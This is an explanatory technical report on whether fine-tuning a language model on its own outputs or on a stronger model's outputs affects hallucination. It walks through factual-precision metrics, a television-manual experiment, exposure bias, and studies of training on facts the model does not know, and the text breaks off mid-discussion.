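# Fine-tuning on a model's own outputs or on a stronger model's outputs: effects on factual accuracy

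## The two sources of training data and how factual accuracy is measured

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a task, such as answering customers' questions about a television. It needs examples of good answers, often hundreds or thousands of them. Having people write these is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model instead, either the one they are about to train or a more capable one. In both cases, the trained model may hallucinate, which means presenting false or unsupported statements as fact. Researchers have asked which source of examples makes it hallucinate less often.

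The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the target, the model uses the prompt and the preceding target tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the target's token more probable. It does this whether or not the target is true, making a wrong date more probable just as it would a correct one, so any gain in accuracy has to come from the choice of targets.

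Self-training and distillation are two ways to get the training targets. *Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) defines self-training as fine-tuning a model on its own outputs, and distillation as fine-tuning it on a stronger model's outputs. The two methods can use the same prompts, training procedure and starting model, and differ only in the generator, which is the model that produces the targets.

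A model can improve by training on answers it could already write if only the best ones are selected. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had a model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 factual questions, scored every answer with an automatic fact checker, and kept the one with the largest share of supported claims as the training target. This kind of training makes the model produce answers like its best ones more often.

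Distillation is the more common practice. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the word to a narrower technique, in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to all possible outputs. The word now usually means training on text generated by a stronger model, which is how this report uses it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes distillation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) as widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading laboratories distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

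The stronger model usually costs more to run, and if another company hosts it, the organisation may have to send private documents outside. Some providers also restrict what customers do with the outputs. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid using the service to train competing models without approval. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars using outputs to develop competing models, except to customise models through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

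### Wording, facts and checking

People call all such training text "synthetic data", but it can vary independently in who words it, where its facts come from, and who, if anyone, checks it before training. The generator may restate a document in its prompt or draw on information stored in its weights. The checker may be a person with the source document, another model with the same document, or the generator judging its own work.

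The television data that Lewis and colleagues used includes the question "How do I select Dynamic mode?" Suppose the manual gives the path as Settings, Picture, Picture Mode, Dynamic, but the smaller model, without the manual, tends to answer Menu, Display, Dynamic, which is the path on a different television.

With the manual in the prompt, the smaller model writes one sentence with the right path and the stronger model perhaps writes a numbered list with the same path, so their answers differ in wording but hardly at all in fact. Without the manual, the smaller model writes the wrong path, while the stronger model may or may not have learned the right one for this television. The check then determines which answers enter the training set.

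| Who words the answer | Source of its facts | Checked against the manual | Checked by the generator's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model to be trained | Manual | Right path in familiar wording; the check catches copying slips | Right path in familiar wording; some slips survive |
| The model to be trained | Memory | The wrong path fails, and the checker corrects or drops it | The wrong path passes if the model is confident of it |
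| A stronger model | Manual | Right path in the stronger model's wording; the check catches slips | Right path in the stronger model's wording; some slips survive |
| A stronger model | Memory | A right path passes; the checker corrects or drops a wrong one | A right path passes, and so does a confident mistake, which the trained model may never have made before |

If the example goes into training with no check at all, every error in it goes in too.

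The stronger model's wider knowledge therefore matters most in the rows where the model has to recall facts from memory. When the facts are in the manual, the stronger model's remaining advantage is careful reading and clear writing, and the smaller model may do both well enough. Where the facts come from can therefore be enough to change the result of a comparison between self-training and distillation.

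Experiments seldom keep the three completely separate. In the television study, GPT-4o, the stronger of the two generators, also cleaned both training sets, and a checker that rewrites faulty sentences adds its own wording to the text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, a 2025 study, comes closer to separating them. It varies the source of the facts (a reference document or the model's own generations) independently of the check (comparison with the document, or a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true). Even there, a separate model, Llama 3 8B, turned the surviving claims back into prose, so the wording of the "self-generated" text was only partly the trained model's own.

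### With and without a document

In closed-book answering, the prompt contains no document, so the model answers from what its weights store. In grounded answering, the prompt contains a source document, chosen by a person or retrieved by a search system. A closed-book assistant can give the path to Dynamic mode only if it learned that path in training, whereas a grounded one has to find the path in the document and restate it. If the search returned the wrong page, the grounded assistant should say that the page does not contain the answer. Lewis and colleagues made training examples of this case by replacing the correct passage with a random one.

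A document in the prompt does not guarantee a correct answer. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked three commercial systems for short biographies and had people check every claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 71.5% of the claims from PerplexityAI, which searched the web, compared with 58.3% for ChatGPT and 42.5% for InstructGPT, neither of which used search. PerplexityAI sometimes copied search results that were wrong or had little to do with the person.

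The generator can have information that the trained model lacks. A developer can include the manual in the generator's prompt, collect its answers, and then train on the questions and answers alone. The trained model then has to store the path in its weights. This teaches the model new facts, which works differently from teaching it to use facts it already has. Chen and colleagues' ten-answer procedure does the latter. The model wrote every target from its own memory, so training mainly changes which of its possible statements it tends to make. Training can also teach it when not to answer. The difference matters because several studies suggest that fine-tuning on facts a model does not know can make it hallucinate more.

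### Accuracy, precision and saying less

For questions with short answers, graders can mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The abstention rate is the share it declines to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Some studies also report accuracy on attempted questions only.

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and a single mark fits it badly. The best-known measure for such answers is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced. It breaks an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and looks for each of them in a chosen source. If an answer y contains T claims and the source supports S of them, its factual precision is

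f(y) = S / T

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it answers. Prompts it declines drop out. Every claim has equal weight, however trivial, and the method assumes that support is beyond debate and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit those assumptions fairly well.

Here is an invented biography with ten claims:

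> Ilse Brandvold was a Norwegian botanist. She was born in Bergen in 1884 and studied in Copenhagen. She catalogued the mosses of Svalbard, published the catalogue in 1921, taught in Oslo, received a royal medal and died in 1952.

Suppose the reference article confirms her nationality, profession, birthplace, birth year, work on mosses and teaching in Oslo. But it gives a different place of study (Uppsala), catalogue date (1923) and year of death (1949), and it doesn't mention a medal. The article supports six of the ten claims, so precision is 60%. The medal claim counts against the answer as much as a wrong date does, even if she did receive one.

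A more cautious model might write only that Ilse Brandvold was a Norwegian botanist born in Bergen. All three claims in this biography are supported, so its precision is 100%. We can also apply the short-answer measures by turning each of the ten claims into a question and having each model answer only the questions its biography covered.

| Measure | Full biography | Cautious biography |
|---|---|---|
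| Claims stated | 10 | 3 |
| Supported claims | 6 | 3 |
| Factual precision | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the ten questions | 60% | 30% |
| Abstention rate on the ten questions | 0% | 70% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 100% |

The cautious model has no knowledge that the other lacks, and it gives the reader half as many correct facts. Refusing whole prompts has a similar effect on the score. If the first model also refused a prompt about a second, more obscure person, its abstention rate over the two prompts would be 50% and its FActScore would still be 60%.

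Studies usually guard against this by also measuring the amount of detail, which they count in two ways. Chen and colleagues count supported claims (six for the full biography in the example and three for the cautious one), while *Factuality Finetuning* counts all claims in answers that are not refusals (ten and three). Counting supported claims is safer, because a model can inflate the total by inventing things. Studies can also measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes a way to measure it using a reference list of facts drawn from retrieved documents. A simpler substitute treats a fixed number K of supported claims as enough and scores recall as S / K, up to a maximum of 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the answer. With K at 10, the full biography scores 60% and the cautious one 30%.

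Min and colleagues also scored Alpaca and Vicuna, two early distilled models. Both were made from Meta's LLaMA model, Alpaca by training it on data from InstructGPT and Vicuna by training it on data from ChatGPT. The 7-billion-parameter versions both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca stated about 17 facts per biography and Vicuna about 46. Alpaca therefore gave roughly 7 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones per biography, while Vicuna gave roughly 18 supported and 27 unsupported. Which model is more accurate depends on whether errors or omissions matter more to the reader.

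The same thing happens within a single model before and after training. In *Factuality Finetuning*, training Mistral 7B on its own filtered biographies raised precision from 29.6% to 76.6%, while claims per answer fell from 63.1 to 10.5 and abstention rose from 1.2% to 29.3%. Multiplying the averages gives about 19 supported claims per answer before training and 8 after. Much of the shortening came from the experimental design, because the experimenters trimmed the training texts to equal numbers of claims to make their fine-tuned models comparable with one another. Even so, the rise in precision is a poor measure of how much the answers improved.

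In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one small model with five published methods for improving factuality. The method with the highest precision on biographies produced an average of 0.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 12 for the model before retraining. Another method, FLAME, which uses a model's own answers as targets for factual questions, raised accuracy on the short questions the model attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%. This was because the model declined more questions, and its accuracy over all the questions went from 3.4% to 3.2%.

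Detail can also mislead. When Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was high in both precision and detail but nearly useless.

Measured precision also depends on the source used to check the facts. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote at length, and their ranking changed. A precision figure therefore means little unless its source is named, and two figures are comparable only if they were checked against the same source.

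### Perplexity

One more quantity describes the training text itself. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of N tokens to which the model assigns the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each given the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Suppose an answer consists of two tokens, "Open" and "Settings", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the answer to the same instruction is instead "Access Settings", with probabilities of 0.02 for "Access" and 0.125 for "Settings", the perplexity rises to 20.

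Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Supervised fine-tuning lowers that average, so a high-perplexity example generally changes the weights more than a familiar one does. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, while a stronger model's text may not. Lewis and colleagues used perplexity to compare their two generators, computing it for each question and answer with the manual passage in the prompt. But high perplexity can come from an unfamiliar fact as well as from unfamiliar phrasing, and a popular falsehood in ordinary words can have very low perplexity.

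## Writing answers from a supplied document: the television-manual experiment

Lewis and colleagues gave the manual for a Samsung television to a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and to GPT-4o, and had each write question-and-answer pairs. They then trained one copy of Llama on its own pairs and another on GPT-4o's. The two copies answered questions about the television roughly equally well. Lewis and colleagues found this surprising and proposed exposure bias as an explanation, but their evidence for that explanation is weaker than their evidence that the two copies performed similarly.

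### The design

Earlier researchers had collected the questions. Annotators wrote 684 about the television's manual, of which 534 were used for training, 100 for development and 50 for a final "regular" test. Another 3,000 came from community forums, apparently mostly Amazon product pages, and 100 of these became a "challenge" test. Forum questions are messier, and the manual often has no answer to them. One customer asked how many inches the television would stick out from the wall, and another asked about the return policy. Only 26% of the forum questions in the development set were answerable.

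Lewis and colleagues made the synthetic training data from the 208 sections of the manual that the 534 training questions refer to. Llama-3 and GPT-4o each wrote two question-answer pairs per section, for a total of 416 pairs per model. The two training sets were the same size and drew on the same sections, so neither had the advantage of covering more of the manual.

GPT-4o then cleaned both sets in two steps. It first compared each answer with the manual section and labelled it as good or as having a fault, such as a hallucination or an omission. It then rewrote the faulty answers, with instructions to change as little as possible.

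The trained models also had a manual section in the prompt during testing, so they were always answering from supplied text. Each regular question was already paired with a section, and for the forum questions GPT-4o had picked the most relevant section it could find. The experiment therefore doesn't test the search step, where a real customer-service system can also fail.

Each generator wrote its own questions and answers, so the two training sets differ in what the questions cover in each section as well as in how the answers are phrased. The difference in questions is important to the explanation given later.

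Lewis and colleagues scored the replies with FActScore and with human raters. FActScore used the manual as the source and GPT-4o-mini as the checker. It normally splits an answer into sentences before extracting claims, but they removed this step because GPT-4o and the model trained on its data often wrote numbered lists. Splitting these lists produced absurd claims, such as that the telephone number of Samsung's contact centre is 1. In one sound answer about remote support, the checker marked 7 of 19 claims as false. Without the splitting, the same answer yielded eight sensible claims. Keeping the standard procedure would have given the self-trained model an advantage from its formatting alone. FActScore also gave an appropriate "I don't know" reply only 50%, so they used it on the annotators' questions and left the forum questions to human raters.

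Three doctoral students in linguistics rated 100 replies from each model, half to regular questions and half to forum questions. They labeled a reply a hallucination if it contained information absent from the manual section. They labeled it good if it answered correctly, or if it declined to answer when the section had no answer. Each reply received the label most raters chose, or the most severe label if all three disagreed. All three agreed on 63% of the replies.

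### The results

| Model | FActScore on 50 regular questions | Good replies in 100 | Hallucinations in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, untuned | 0.908 | 75 | 13 |
| Llama-3 trained on its own pairs | 0.921 | 82 | 7 |
| Llama-3 trained on GPT-4o's pairs | 0.912 | 78 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 0.932 | 88 | 9 |

The self-trained model scores slightly higher than the distilled one in every column. But when Lewis and colleagues ran both models on the 534 human-written training questions, which neither had seen, the distilled model scored higher, with 0.896 to the self-trained model's 0.888.

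A confidence interval shows how little a lead of 82 to 78 means. If we treat the two sets of 100 ratings as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.056

and the 95% interval is 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.056, or from −7 to +15 percentage points. The self-trained model might be moderately worse than the distilled one or a good deal better. For hallucinations, the interval runs from about 9 fewer per hundred replies to 6 more.

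Both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison could be more sensitive, but the self-trained model's lead still wouldn't be statistically significant. In the most favourable case, the raters judged the two models differently on only four questions and preferred the self-trained model on all four. Four disagreements would all favour the same model by chance one time in eight, well above the usual one-in-twenty threshold.

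The larger set of 534 questions allows a tighter estimate. In another comparison on those questions, Lewis and colleagues report a difference of 0.0277 with a t-statistic of 3.29, which implies a standard error of about 0.0084. If the same error applies here, the advantage of GPT-4o's data is between −0.9 and +2.4 points of FActScore. A large advantage for either source is therefore unlikely, but GPT-4o's data could still have an advantage nearly as big as the 2.5-point gap between the two generators, untuned Llama-3 and GPT-4o, on the regular test. These intervals reflect only the choice of test questions. Training the same model again with a different random order of examples could also change the scores.

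Human raters scored the two models identically on the regular questions, with 46 good replies out of 50 and two hallucinations each. The four-reply gap comes entirely from how often the models appropriately declined to answer forum questions. The self-trained model did so 25 times and the distilled one 21 times, while each correctly answered 11. The ratings give no evidence that either model had become better than the other at getting facts out of the manual.

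A tie could also mean that neither kind of training did much. Neither model is clearly better than untuned Llama-3, since even the rise from 75 to 82 good replies has an interval of −4 to +18. Training may, however, have led the models to tell the customer more. On the regular questions, the self-trained model's replies were 55% longer than untuned Llama-3's and the distilled model's were 65% longer, and neither lost precision. The raters found four incomplete answers from the untuned model, one from the self-trained model and none from the distilled one.

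### A stronger model in both arms

GPT-4o cleaned both training sets, so the experiment compares two sources of drafts after the same strong model has edited them. It doesn't show how Llama-3 would have done if trained on its own uncleaned drafts. The procedure also wouldn't help an organisation that wanted to self-train to avoid sending its documents to an outside company, because the cleaning step sends them to one.

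Lewis and colleagues tried other cleaners on a different training set. They had Llama-3-8B answer the 534 human-written training questions, then cleaned the answers in several ways. A model trained on the uncleaned answers scored 0.880 on the regular test. Cleaning by GPT-4o raised the score to 0.897, and hand-correction by the first author left it almost unchanged at 0.881. Cleaning by Llama-3-70B, a larger relative of the trained model, lowered it to 0.820.

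The two automatic cleaners differ by 7.6 points, about eight times the gap between the two generators on the same 50 questions. After this result, Lewis and colleagues used GPT-4o for all further cleaning. That was sensible for building a good product, but it left out the most informative comparison, which was to train a model on Llama-3's synthetic pairs cleaned by a Llama model or not cleaned. Given how Llama-3-70B's cleaning affected the crowdsourced set, we can't assume that self-training would have done as well without GPT-4o's cleaning.

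All the models trained on answers to human-written questions also scored below untuned Llama-3's 0.908, even when GPT-4o had done the cleaning. Human raters judged 70 of that version's replies good, compared with 82 when Llama-3 wrote the questions as well. Who wrote the questions seems to have mattered more than who wrote the answers. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people's questions are more varied and so harder to learn from. The ratio of distinct two-word sequences to text length was 0.345 for the human questions, 0.270 for Llama-3's and 0.263 for GPT-4o's. The human questions were also less alike in meaning. However, Llama-3 was prompted to keep its answers to the human questions "short and conversational", and models trained on those answers wrote shorter replies, so the variety of the questions may not fully explain the lower scores.

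### Examples with the wrong passage

The best model in the study was trained on 100 extra examples. To make them, Lewis and colleagues copied 100 questions from the self-training set, replaced the correct manual section with a random one, and had Llama-3 reply. Given the question about Dynamic mode and a passage about video compression, Llama-3 apologised and wrote that it could not find any information about selecting Dynamic mode there. From such a reply, the customer can tell that the system understood the question but the search failed, which a bare "I don't know" doesn't make clear.

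With these examples added, FActScore rose from 0.921 to 0.946 and good replies from 82 to 91. This was the only model that raters judged significantly better than untuned Llama-3 (p = 0.0026). Nearly all the improvement came on forum questions, where good replies rose from 36 to 44 out of 50. Across all 100 replies, hallucinations fell only from seven to six, while miscellaneous errors fell from seven to two. The rating instructions illustrate a miscellaneous error with a customer who asks whether the television supports HDR 10, a video format. The reply begins "No" and then states that the document does not mention it, so the customer would probably conclude that the television lacks the feature. The extra examples seem to have taught the model to phrase its refusals better, and perhaps to refuse a little more reliably.

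This gain is not evidence for self-training over distillation, because Lewis and colleagues added such examples only to Llama-3's set, which they chose for its low cost and good results. Swapping passages works with any generator, and GPT-4o could have written the refusals just as easily. The model with 91 good replies had 516 training examples, while the distilled model had 416. A fair comparison would have added the hundred extra examples to both sets.

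Ohio State University's *Self-Training for the Win!* (2025), a short post by one of the paper's authors, says self-training matched distillation in getting the small Llama model to work better than GPT-4o. But only the model with the refusal examples scored above GPT-4o on both FActScore and good replies, where it led 91 to 88. Without those examples, the self-trained model scored below GPT-4o on both.

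### Exposure bias

Lewis and colleagues had reason to expect GPT-4o's data to produce better results, since GPT-4o is the more capable model. They conjecture that the benefit of the data's higher quality was cancelled by exposure bias, a mismatch between how a language model trains and how it generates text.

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of an answer from the preceding words in the training data, but when it later answers a customer, it predicts from words it wrote itself. Suppose GPT-4o wrote the training answers, and they usually begin "To select Dynamic mode, follow these steps" and continue with a numbered list. The model then gets practice in continuing such lists. If it instead begins an answer with "You'll find Dynamic mode under", the answer is unlike the text it trained on, and a mistake becomes more likely. Each mistake makes the answer less like the training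 text, which makes the next mistake more likely still. A model's own answers mostly begin in ways it would produce anyway, so training on them should reduce the mismatch.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put limits on how bad this can get. Let ε be the model's average error per token when the preceding text comes from the source it is imitating. Over an answer of T tokens, its total error when it continues its own text lies between

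Tε and T²ε.

The lower figure applies if mistakes do not build on one another, and the upper one is the worst case, in which they build up at every step. When GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continued Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens, its accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. When it always chose the most probable token, the total error was about 61% higher than it would have been if mistakes had not built on one another.

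Other researchers have found a smaller effect. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that the mismatch reduced quality somewhat, but the loss did not increase as the preceding text got longer. Models often recovered from a bad start, so the problem of exposure bias may be overestimated.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that exposure bias was partly responsible for translation systems' hallucinations on text from unfamiliar fields. A training method that avoids exposure bias reduced the problem, and they argue that such methods can help with unfamiliar text even when they don't help with familiar text. This would fit the television results rather well, since the two models tied on regular questions and the self-trained one led on the odd forum questions, but the lead is too small to be strong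 evidence.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, studied distillation with long chains of reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, the smaller model's predictions after its own text differed more from its predictions after the stronger model's text. They also found that when the smaller model writes and the stronger one supervises, the stronger model gives poor guidance once the text has gone wrong. In their method, the smaller model writes until it strays too far, and the stronger model then supplies a correction from the last sound step. This improved reasoning scores by roughly 3% on average. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes the same trade-off between text that resembles the learner's and text on which the teacher is reliable. Lewis and colleagues' cleaned self-training data is a similar compromise, with Llama-3's wording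 where GPT-4o found no fault and GPT-4o's corrections elsewhere.

The television replies averaged only about 45 words on the regular questions, so mistakes had much less room to accumulate than in a 512-token passage or a long proof. There may also have been no loss of accuracy to explain, since both generators had the manual and the same editor corrected both sets of answers. If GPT-4o's cleaned answers were hardly more accurate than Llama-3's, we would expect the tie with or without exposure bias.

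### The perplexity test

To support their conjecture, Lewis and colleagues used untuned Llama-3's perplexity as a measure of familiarity. For each manual section, they took the difference between the two generators' question-answer pairs:

ΔPP = PP(q_G, a_G | c) − PP(q_L, a_L | c)

Here c is the manual section in the prompt, q_G and a_G are GPT-4o's question and answer about it, and q_L and a_L are Llama-3's. A positive value means Llama-3 assigns a lower probability to GPT-4o's pair than to its own.

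They then sorted the sections by ΔPP and built two mixed training sets, each with half its pairs from GPT-4o and half from Llama-3. The "best blend" takes GPT-4o's pairs where ΔPP is lowest and Llama-3's where it is highest. The "worst blend" does the opposite. With four sections and made-up perplexities, it works like this:

| Manual section | GPT-4o's pair | Llama-3's pair | ΔPP | Best blend takes | Worst blend takes |
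|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Guide | 6 | 9 | −3 | GPT-4o's (6) | Llama-3's (9) |
| Eco Solution | 7 | 8 | −1 | GPT-4o's (7) | Llama-3's (8) |
| Picture modes | 10 | 8 | +2 | Llama-3's (8) | GPT-4o's (10) |
| Remote support | 14 | 7 | +7 | Llama-3's (7) | GPT-4o's (14) |
| Average | 9.25 | 8 | | 7 | 10.25 |

The best blend has a lower average perplexity than either generator's full set, and the worst blend has a higher one. Both blends cover the same sections and contain equal amounts of each generator's writing.

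On the 534 human-written questions, the model trained on the best blend scored 0.910 and the one trained on the worst blend scored 0.883, a significant difference (p = 0.0011). The models trained on unmixed sets scored in between, and no other difference was significant. The best blend's model scored 1.5 points higher than the model trained on GPT-4o's data alone. That gap is less than two standard errors by the estimate used earlier, so mixing the sources may not be better than choosing one.

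The blends are good evidence that the choice of examples affects factual precision and that perplexity can guide that choice, but much weaker evidence about why self-training tied with distillation. For familiarity to explain the tie, Llama-3's pairs would have to be noticeably more familiar to it than GPT-4o's. The questions' average perplexity was 13.0 in Llama-3's set and 13.4 in GPT-4o's, a difference of about 3%, while questions written by people averaged 15.3. The answers may differ more, especially since GPT-4o often writes lists, but Lewis and colleagues do not give their averages.

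Perplexity is also a poor measure of exposure bias. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per token, but only 0.40 with the error that accumulated as the model generated its own text. They tested a finished model on new text, whereas Lewis and colleagues measured the perplexity of training text before any fine-tuning, so the figures don't apply directly to the latter experiment. But they show that a model can predict text well and still accumulate errors when it writes by itself.

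A more direct test exists. Arora and colleagues calculate the excess error as a percentage of what the model would make without accumulation:

excess = (R − lε) / (lε) × 100%

where R is the total error over l tokens of the model's own writing. If a model's error is 0.05 per token, then 40 tokens should bring a total of 2, and a measured total of 3 means an excess of 50%. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version of this measure for distilled models. If exposure bias explained the television result, the distilled model should have a larger excess than the self-trained one. The calculation needs a reference model that gives a probability for every token, which makes it harder to do with a commercial model such as GPT-4o.

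The blends may also differ in ways other than familiarity. Because each generator wrote its own questions, a pair with low perplexity may contain an easier question. It may also contain an answer that copies the manual closely, since copied words are easy to predict when the passage is in the prompt. Training on such answers would teach the model to copy, which would raise its FActScore. The scores could therefore differ even if unfamiliar wording did no harm.

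Leftover errors could have the same effect. A statement with no basis in the manual section is harder to predict from it, so high-perplexity pairs may include more of the hallucinations that GPT-4o missed in cleaning. The worst-performing blend would then have trained the model on more false statements. Separating these explanations would require keeping the question and the facts fixed and changing only the wording of the answer.

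## Training on facts the model does not know

In the television experiment, both generators wrote from the manual. A stronger generator that writes from memory will add facts to the training data that the smaller model has never stored. According to a well-known argument, training on those facts makes the smaller model hallucinate more, even if they are all true.

In a 2023 talk, "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT", OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that fine-tuning a language model on facts it does not know teaches it to make up answers. According to The Decoder, he described the model as a graph of facts from its original training, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads the graph and writes out an answer. If the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to look the answer up. If the data includes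 a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph doesn't contain "Solo", training still pushes the model to produce a title, so it learns to make one up.

Applied to distillation, the argument has three premises:

1. A stronger generator writing from memory states facts that the trained model lacks.
2. Fine-tuning rewards the trained model for stating them anyway.
3. The model picks up a habit of answering without knowledge, and the habit carries over to other questions.

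If all three are true, a model trained on a stronger model's answers should hallucinate more than one trained on its own answers, which contain only what it could already say. Schulman predicted this for small models trained on ChatGPT's output using the Alpaca recipe.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained why the habit of making up answers should spread to other questions. If the model lacks a fact, training may simply make it memorise that one answer, which does no harm but little good, since the point of training is to improve answers to other questions. Or training may change how the model answers in general, in which case it learns to make things up. Goldberg confined the argument to questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge. If the prompt contains a text with the answer, the model can use the text, so the argument gives no reason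 to expect a penalty for distillation in the television experiment. Goldberg also noted the opposite mismatch, in which the stronger model declines a question that the smaller one could have answered. Training on that refusal makes the smaller model withhold something it knows.

One reader of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so it might add the missing fact to the model's knowledge, as the original training did. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which supervised fine-tuning had reduced hallucination. The carry-over premise is an empirical claim that researchers were still calling a conjecture a year later.

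### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on two kinds of ChatGPT output. One was a broad mix, mostly conversations that users had posted online. The other was about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

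| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has. Citing Schulman and Goldberg, they added that developers may even want to avoid training a model to imitate better ones, because this trains it to guess.

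The researchers' scores are weak evidence for that advice. ChatGPT wrote the short answers from memory too, and some of those answers must have been new to LLaMA, yet accuracy rose by five to seven points. Accuracy may have fallen after the broad mix because of its format, since the researchers suspect that chatty training data clashes with the benchmarks. They also did not train a model on LLaMA's own answers, so they could not compare the effects of those answers with the effects of ChatGPT's.

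Training on the conversations did teach the model ChatGPT's authoritative tone. GPT-4 judged 57% of the untuned model's replies to be authoritative, and 98% after training on the largest set, the same as for ChatGPT. The distilled models sounded as confident as ChatGPT even when they were wrong, and crowd workers often rated their replies as highly as ChatGPT's.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

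To test the argument, researchers need a way to tell which facts a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, which are partly random. They then sorted the questions into four classes.

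| Class | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

A correct answer that a model wrote itself can hardly be Unknown in this sense. So if someone removes the model's wrong answers, self-training introduces almost no unknown facts, while distillation can introduce many. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts, but they took their answers from Wikidata, a public database, and did not compare answers written by different models.

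They built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. They trained on each set for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time the model reproduced every training answer. They also recorded when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. The model learned Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. At the peak it had learned few of them, and removing the Unknown questions from the training data made almost no difference to its accuracy at that point.

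When a model was trained only on Unknown answers, its accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.5% at its early peak to 25.8% after 50 epochs. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same period, so it now missed questions that it used to answer reliably.

A linear formula fits the test accuracy well across all their training sets:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K/N − 8.3 × U/N

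Here N is the number of training examples, and K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell by the same amount after the early peak, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested kinds of question that were not in the training data. The formula had the same form, but the penalty was 3.0 instead of 8.3. Learning new answers to "Where is X located?" could make the model worse at "Who founded Y?", although the two questions have no obvious connection. This was the best evidence at the time that the effect carried over to other kinds of question. Gekhman and colleagues took it as further evidence that the model had learned to answer without a basis in its knowledge.

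In the same study, training only on MaybeKnown questions gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown questions, because the model became better at questions it had previously answered correctly only some of the time. Self-training only on the answers a model is surest of might therefore leave some of its knowledge unused.

Finally, they replaced the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8% at the early peak, and it no longer fell with longer training. But the model attempted only 58.7% of the questions. Out of every hundred questions, it answered about 36 correctly and 22 incorrectly, compared with 43 and 57 before.

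### What the model says about unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a more exact version of the habit. When a model has no useful association between a training question and its answer, it can still reduce its training loss by predicting the kind of answer such questions usually get. The best single prediction for all of them is

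P* = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples i

where L is the loss and sᵢ is the target for example i. In supervised fine-tuning, P* is simply the mix of answers that the unfamiliar examples have. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

In an experiment with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, one training set had B as the correct answer to half of the unfamiliar questions and C as the correct answer to the other half. The correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly across all four letters. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C.

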